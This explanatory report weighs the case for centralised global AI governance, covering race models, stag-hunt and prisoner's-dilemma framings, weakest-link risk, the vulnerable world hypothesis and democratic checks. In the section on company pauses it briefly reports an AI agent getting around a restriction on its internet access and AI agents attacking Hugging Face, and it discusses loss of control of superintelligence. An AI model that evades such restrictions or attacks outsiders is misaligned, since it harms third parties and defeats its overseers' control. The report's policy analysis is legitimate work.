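# Does advanced AI need centralised global governance? How to judge the case, and how to divide power between companies, states and international bodies

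## What centralised governance means, and who holds power over AI now

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of laws, institutions and company rules that determine which AI systems developers may build, who may use them and who is responsible for the damage they cause. Companies and national governments make nearly all of these decisions today. Centralised global governance would give some of these decisions to an international body. The idea has precedents in the first half of the twentieth century, when British and American internationalists campaigned to put aviation, and then atomic energy, under international control. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, both campaigns failed but led to more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy.

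Interest in doing something similar for AI has grown quickly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 high-level week of the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by asking states to begin talks on a shared framework for AI risks. His reason, quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), was that AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

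Anyone judging a proposal to centralise AI governance has to decide whether a particular power, such as the power to stop the release of a model, should move away from its present holder. The word "centralised" gives little help, because people use it for several quite different changes.

### Level, task and force

Every proposal of this kind chooses the level at which decisions are made, which may be a company, a state, a coalition of states or the whole world. It also chooses the tasks of a central body, which could inform governments, set standards, license developers, inspect them, prohibit certain work, or develop AI itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups international functions into scientific work (research, development and the spread of technology) and rulemaking with enforcement, and sketches four model bodies to carry them out. Finally, each proposal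 chooses whether the body can bind its members or they are free to ignore it.

These choices vary independently, so a global body can be much weaker than a national one. The UN's scientific panel on AI works at world level, but its role is to publish. One of its papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A state that merged its AI companies into a single national laboratory and banned anyone else on its soil from training large models would concentrate far more power than the panel holds, without any international body taking part.

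| Arrangement | Level | Task | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | World | Informing | Voluntary |
| Risk framework that Guterres wants states to discuss | World | Setting standards, sharing incident reports | Voluntary |
| US order of June 2026 against foreign access to two AI models | State | Prohibiting | Binding |
| World agency that licenses developers (imagined) | World | Licensing | Binding |
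| National laboratory with a monopoly (imagined) | State | Developing, prohibiting | Binding |

Voluntary and binding rules are less distinct than the table suggests. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron spoke of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. If large markets imposed this condition, a company could still decline to sign, but it would lose its customers there.

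Researchers also disagree about what "centralised" means. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) call an arrangement centralised when a single umbrella body has authority over an issue. They treat this as a matter of degree, with trade under the World Trade Organization near the centralised end and the many separate environmental treaties much nearer the other. In examining whether one project or several should build the most advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use "centralised" only where a single project does the training. They don't count strict licensing of many companies as centralised, because no licensee gains sole control of the technology.

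So a world agency that licensed twenty developers would be centralised as Cihon and colleagues use the word, but not as Davidson and Hadshar use it. Both usages are reasonable, since Cihon and colleagues are interested in whether rules fit together, and Davidson and Hadshar in whether one organisation ends up with too much power. But two people using the word differently can easily misunderstand each other, and the only way to avoid this is to say each time which decision would move, from whom, and to whom.

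### Terms the argument needs

Advanced AI means AI that could deeply change economies, security and politics. It includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and anything more capable. Definitions of AGI vary. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, describes it as intelligence comparable to a human's. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay Mustafa Suleyman co-wrote while he led the AI company Inflection, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance on any given task.

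Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. However, US officials now also use "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China (announcement covered in Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) is therefore about AI in general. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Coeckelbergh points out that scientists disagree about whether progress will accelerate like this and whether AGI would threaten human survival.

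Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *The AI power paradox* reported that the compute used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year over the preceding decade. Compute interests regulators because training on this scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a government can control the sale of chips. The same essay notes that this control has limits, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and anyone who obtains a copy can copy it again.

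An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. At the summit, Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent, a program that acts on its own, hacks a bank in Barbados. She thinks it should. Subsidiarity, which this report later uses to test proposals, is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well.

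### Who can decide what in late 2026

A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the strongest models. They choose what a model can do, who gets access and on what terms. Much of the underlying science began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models on Stanford's AI index, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. Companies can also refuse governments. Anthropic, an American frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable models of its time), refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

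In 2023, *The AI power paradox* reasonably predicted that a few private companies would largely determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. It said that China, which had closely integrated its technology companies with the state, might be an exception.

Events in 2026 fit that prediction badly. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude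 Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

The Chinese government's reach has been at least as great. Manus, a maker of AI agents, began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and sold itself to the American company Meta for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal, although neither company was Chinese at the time, as The Irish Times' *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026) points out. Liu (2026), in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*, cites a Financial Times report that Beijing had barred two of the founders from leaving the country, which left them in a weak position to resist. A person with knowledge of the decision thought it was mainly a warning, since a finished deal is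 hard to undo. But *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that by August Manus was becoming independent again.

In one case a government stopped access to a model, and in the other a government stopped a sale. That is a real power, but a narrower one than deciding how a company should train and test its next model. Making those decisions takes technical knowledge, and the companies hold most of it. Even where governments have applied familiar laws such as antitrust to technology companies, *Silicon Sovereigns* describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned".

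States without a frontier developer have fewer ways to control AI. They can regulate its use on their own territory, and they can bargain as customers. Mottley, for example, wants her government to require an off-switch in anything it buys. The European Union's market is large enough to give it some bargaining power, but Barbados's gives it very little. Many governments would also struggle to cope with an incident. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams between them and low-income countries have six, according to World Development Report figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

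The same states mostly have no part in writing the rules. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that a UN advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 were party to all of them, while more than a hundred states were party to none. When a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two models, users abroad lost access too, and their own governments had no formal control over the order.

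International bodies hold the least power. Guterres's proposed framework would combine safety tests, standards, transparency, independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework is not a treaty or a regulation, and that Guterres spoke of strengthening national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, but signing it does not give anyone the authority to inspect a laboratory.

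The US and China, the two governments that could change this, prefer to deal with each other. Besides the dialogue, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

### Three positions on whether power should move

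People who want a global authority start from the fact that AI's effects cross borders and national laws mostly do not. Coeckelbergh makes this a moral argument, objecting that national rules leave people who live elsewhere unprotected. He also sets out a harsher version based on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without a common ruler would be nasty, brutish and short. On that version, states with no authority above them will race each other and neglect safety. Coeckelbergh thinks the case for global governance doesn't depend on Hobbes's view or on AGI. *The AI power paradox* adds a practical reason. Models spread so easily that regulation in some countries is of little use while others do nothing, so governance "can have no gaps". These arguments don't settle how much authority a global body should have. Coeckelbergh counts councils and international agreements as global governance,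 so one can accept everything he says about borders without supporting a world regulator.

Others hold that liberal democracies can govern AI themselves. Legislatures, regulators and courts restrain companies, while elections, judges and a free press restrain the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that American effort does more good at home than in diplomacy, though it does not dispute diplomacy's value. It reasons that openings for international cooperation may be brief, and that a country with working rules to export is the most likely to use them. A book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, offers historical examples that could support this view. They are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the British fourteen-day limit on embryo experiments, and the open, cooperative management of internet names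 and addresses. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of the book, finds these choices odd because private interests now drive space exploration and the internet's openness also let surveillance tools spread. Two of the three also depended on cooperation between countries, so they are better evidence that democracies can lead than that they can act alone. Trump rejects global rules for a different reason. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, a position that gives little support to strong regulation at home.

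The remaining position is that the answer depends mainly on how the central body is designed. Cihon and colleagues argue that a single institution would carry more political weight and spare poorer states the cost of sending people to many separate forums. They also note that such bodies can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs; in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. A central body will probably have to choose between strict rules for a few members and weak rules for many. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed institution with a coherent set of issues could do good, while a bad one, once in place, might block anything better and leave the world worse off than the present patchwork of institutions. They expected the patchwork to last for the time being, and wanted somebody to monitor whether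 it was organising itself or failing.

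## Why national action might not be enough

The present patchwork would be enough if each state could protect its people by governing the developers within its borders. Supporters of an international authority doubt that states can do this, for three reasons. Rivals competing to build advanced AI may cut back on safety even if none of them wants to. The least careful developer could cause a disaster that harms people everywhere. And someone may invent a technology so destructive that separate governments can't contain it. Each reason supports a different kind of authority, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

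### The race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition erodes safety, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

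A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. When μ is small, a team gains a lot by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose the same level of safety, s, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth s to a team, and losing is worth nothing. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which increases its expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But the risk of disaster also rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. At s = 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so both teams cut their safety. They keep cutting until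 s = 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

This leaves both teams worse off. If both had chosen full safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5, but in equilibrium each has an expected payoff of 0.25.

The general formula for this case, with n teams, gives a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

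| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and in the two-team case without information, halving it eliminates the risk. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is about 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take chances in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

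Surprisingly, ignorance of capabilities is always the safest condition in the model. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2.

These percentages are worthless as forecasts because the teams in the model choose once, face no regulator, learn nothing from near misses and care only about who wins and whether the winner's AI causes a disaster. The direction of the effects is more credible, and it suggests that an international body could help by encouraging teams to merge, making them less hostile to each other, or holding them to an agreed level of safety. A body that only published how far each team had got might do harm. The model doesn't cover publishing each team's precautions, which could have a quite different effect.

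### Two games with different remedies

The two-team case with full enmity is a prisoner's dilemma. Whenever the rival's safety level is above the equilibrium, a team gains by cutting its own, so both end up worse off. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development as a whole has this structure. His conditions are several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the others do, a shared loss when everybody defects, and obstacles to enforcement. He thinks AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons were, partly because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. The paper is a preliminary draft, and critics of the race argument deny its most important condition, that each actor always does better by defecting.

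Their objection is that each side may prefer mutual restraint even to winning alone. A government that thinks it might lose control of superintelligence has little reason to rush ahead of a rival that is holding back. In that case the game is a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. These illustrative payoffs show the difference:

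| Game and own choice | Payoff if the rival restrains itself | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: racing | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: racing | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whichever column the other player chooses. In the stag hunt, a player does best by matching the other's choice, so the decision depends on what that player expects the other to do. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a player thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint too.

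The remedies therefore differ. Players in a stag hunt need assurance, which they can get from inspections, open communication and a record of kept promises, while a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs, such as penalties. Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation, but as Dasdan points out, the standard proofs assume that players are patient, that they can see each other's actions and that the game has no last round. An intelligence explosion would put the last assumption in doubt, because a side that could win for good would have no later rounds to worry about.

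In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to think the United States and China are in something like a stag hunt. They see three dangers in racing. The first is that a country can lose the race. The second is war, because a race would speed up the automation of military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. A state might also attack first if it feared a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They consider such an attack doubtful while superintelligence remains hypothetical, but more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The third is that humans lose control of the AI, in which case both countries would lose, whoever built it.

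To Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet seem bent on such a race. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources. The United States hasn't raced consistently either, since it has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that America is racing, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt.

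This is a reasonable reading of public behaviour, but public behaviour is the weakest kind of evidence about a programme that a state would want to hide. For the situation to be a stag hunt, leaders must also believe in the danger and prefer restraint to victory, and a shared interest in avoiding disaster does not guarantee either. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when the head of Anthropic proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Neither reaction proves that a government would refuse a verified and equal limit, but they suggest that the two governments do not yet agree on whether they are in a stag hunt.

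Some Americans draw the opposite lesson from the same dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. The lead would help with safety only if the country were willing to make that sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would neither attack first nor catch up, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

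### How the companies behaved

Companies have had chances to give up part of a lead, so their conduct is a partial test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's precautions to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic once pledged in it to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but dropped this unconditional pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is very close to Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, in which a leader with a small lead takes few precautions.

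Yet that summer both leading American companies paused some training without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI suspended other training of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

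The pauses suggest that racing is not always in a company's interest. But they came after security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer whose systems attack outsiders has ordinary legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix them. Most of the pauses were also short. They show that companies will voluntarily accept some disadvantage, but are much weaker evidence on whether a company would give up a year's progress to reduce a risk that falls mainly on other people.

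Many employees of AI companies doubt that national action would be enough. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea of coordinated pacing.

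The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause, and they disagree on much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in, which makes sense if the main problem is a lack of trust. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI describes something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. He says in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* that companies and countries have an interest in accelerating by default, even if humanity would be better off if AI arrived more slowly.

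Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

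Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause in training infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It suggests legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without restraint. Amodei would also keep restricting China's access to advanced chips (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He therefore treats his American rivals as partners in a stag hunt, while treating China largely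 as an opponent to stay ahead of.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call by Anthropic's chief executive for the AI industry to slow down. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would help reduce misuse, but it wouldn't prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

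There are good reasons to be somewhat sceptical of the companies' support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that others will copy its safety practices, because rivals also respond by racing harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. But Karpf objects to who sets the pace, and he agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

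The race between companies is a better argument for national law than for a world authority. Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Congress could set limits for both without a treaty, and neither company would have to trust the other. International authority becomes necessary only if the United States won't set such limits for fear of China, or if developers elsewhere are close enough behind to take the lead. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far China lags and how long that lag would last if the United States slowed down.

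### The least careful developer

Even without a race, some developers will be less careful than others. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods (benefits that no country can keep from the rest) by how national efforts combine. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful attempt, so a single capable country can protect everybody. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could return from any country that still had it. Richer countries that had eliminated smallpox remained at risk until health workers contained the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

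A state that made its own developers perfectly safe would still face the risk from developers elsewhere. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). If one developer is careless and has a 10% chance instead, the total rises to about 25%.

In the same example, much of the risk comes from developers other than the weakest link. The nine careful developers together still produce a risk of nearly 17%. If each of them halved its risk to 1%, the total would fall from 25% to about 18%, roughly the same reduction as making the careless developer as safe as the others. The weakest link accounts for most of the risk only when the rest are already very safe. With nine developers at 0.1% and one at 10%, the total is about 11%, nearly all of it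 due to one developer. National regulation in the leading countries would therefore achieve most of the risk reduction at first, and the case for reaching the remaining developers would grow as those countries' developers became safer.

The calculation assumes that developers fail independently, but they use similar methods and copy one another, so if one misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. If ten developers, each with a 2% yearly risk, always failed together, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be 2% instead of 18%, although ten simultaneous failures could be much worse than one. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 20%. Each developer's risk can also change. A competitor's carelessness can push others to cut corners, as in the race model, while a visible accident can frighten them into taking more care. The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable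 way to measure the real one.

A related problem is that well-meaning developers will disagree about whether a system is safe, and the most optimistic of them can go ahead while the others hold back. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects had any chance of leading the field, so the number is better evidence of how widespread the ambition was than of the present danger.

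The best reply to the weakest-link argument comes from the same paper. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to make such systems safe has strong reason to share the method freely, and others have good reason to adopt it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. On this view, AI safety is more like deflecting an asteroid, because one successful research programme could protect everybody without a central authority.

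That depends on how much extra money and time safety requires. Developers would voluntarily adopt a free method that made their models both safer and more useful. A method that doubled the cost of training, or delayed a release by six months, would appeal least to the developers who most needed it. Rendall and colleagues accept that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, which makes the second case more likely. Shared research still helps in that case, because it makes rules easier to comply with, but somebody has to make the rules and apply them to reluctant developers.

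If only a few countries have the chips and expertise to train dangerous models, they can address the problem through an agreement among themselves, so not every state needs to join. But they may not remain the only ones with that ability. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until, in the long run, people can build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement among a few states would then not cover many of the people able to cause a disaster.

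### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if almost anyone could cause such a disaster. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

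His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult to make. In his version, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. The United States could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Even a few people who wanted to destroy cities could have done so.

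The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for a world order with three features:

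- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

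He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In Type-1, the "easy nukes" case, individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states have strong incentives to use destructive force, for example because whoever strikes first wins. In Type-2b, many actors each have a reason to do a little harm, which adds up to a catastrophe. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident.

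AI might create any of these vulnerabilities. A freely copied model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus would be Type-1. The preventive war that Rendall and colleagues fear would be Type-2a, and an unexpected loss of control would resemble Type-0.

This list implies a need for both better policing and global governance. Only preventive policing could stop a lone attacker who needs no rare materials, and it would have to work in every country, since a virus released in one would spread to the rest. But policing would do little to stop states that have a reason to strike first, because the states are themselves the danger. Bostrom's answer for states is a global authority that can solve coordination problems even when security is at stake. He says a general ability to deal with Type-1 inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance, which has obvious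 dangers of its own.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that any decision about surveillance or global government would have to weigh other strong considerations. He also mentions more limited protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a machine for it. A country could adopt much of this alone, but buyers would then look for a supplier in a country that had not.

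Other writers have questioned the diagnosis. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticises the habit of treating technological progress as something societies can't steer. If a society can decide not to develop a technology, it may not need to watch everybody who might misuse it. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) suggests that a civilisation could also become vulnerable through its own complexity, without any single black ball. If he is right, a worldwide system of control might add to the problem, because everyone would depend on one more complicated system.

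The word "sufficiently" also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a dangerous technology arrived and ordinary national laws contained it, a defender could say that the world had sufficiently left the semi-anarchic condition, or that the real black ball was still to come. Only devastation could settle the question. The hypothesis is therefore a poor reason to create a world authority now, before anyone can identify the capability that the authority would need to contain. It is a better reason to test new models for Type-1 capabilities before release, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

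## The case that liberal democracies already manage public and private power

People who oppose a world authority can accept that racing, careless developers and destructive inventions are dangerous. Their best argument is that liberal democracies have dealt with powerful companies and dangerous machines before, and still have the institutions that did it. A world authority would have to do better than those institutions, and voters would find it much harder to remove.

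### How the checks work

A democracy limits companies in several ways. Competition law keeps one firm from controlling a market, liability makes a firm pay for the damage it causes, and licensing lets a regulator stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it. Courts enforce these rules, and journalists uncover what firms want to hide.

Liability law can give a firm a reason to run safety tests whatever its rivals do. Suppose a test costs $10 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. A firm that never pays for accidents saves $10 million by skipping the test. A firm that must pay in full would take on an expected loss of $50 million by skipping it, so it runs the test. The law has changed the payoffs, as a prisoner's dilemma requires. But a firm with only $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million and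 it will skip the test. For the largest disasters, a democracy therefore has to rely on licensing and inspection.

Voters, constitutions and courts limit governments in turn. Property rights also matter, because a company that officials can seize at will is in no position to refuse them. Anthropic was able to refuse the US military, although the blacklisting that followed shows that refusing can harm a company.

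The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe the result as a "narrow corridor" between the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the despotic Leviathan, a state so strong that it suppresses society. Liberty survives only in this corridor, where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. Both keep trying to gain power, so when the state becomes more capable, courts, newspapers and civic groups must become more capable too.

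This idea gives defenders of national democracy a serious objection to a world authority. A national government faces an electorate, a press and courts that developed alongside it. A world authority with real powers would have no comparable society around it, so it could start outside the corridor.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider how AGI might push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could strengthen the state by making surveillance cheap. Police now look at most camera footage only after somebody reports a crime, but an AI system could analyse all of it continuously and punish every minor offence. They give the example of a Tesla software update that the US road safety regulator recalled in 2022 because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs, which human drivers often do at empty junctions and police mostly tolerate.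 AGI could also weaken the state if criminals and insurgents learned to use it faster than officials did.

In their account, free institutions don't enforce themselves and depend on social and technical conditions that can change, so the historical record may be an unreliable guide. Bullock and colleagues cite a theory that factory work helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If that is right, a state that could replace its workers and officials with AI would have less to fear from strikes or from civil servants who refuse orders. But democracies have adapted to upheaval before. When industrial workers became a political force, governments responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

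### How self-driving cars came under the law

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case for treating AI in this way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that firms have raced to the bottom on safety in many industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Customers couldn't judge how safe the product was, and people outside the firms bore the cost of accidents. The races ended once regulation made the firms bear that cost. Self-driving cars are closer to a pure case of national action than aviation, which also came under some international oversight.

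Narayanan and Kapoor compare four American companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and published safety information voluntarily. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for neglecting safety. Federal, state and local authorities divided the oversight. They set standards, gathered evidence and could take away a company's licence.

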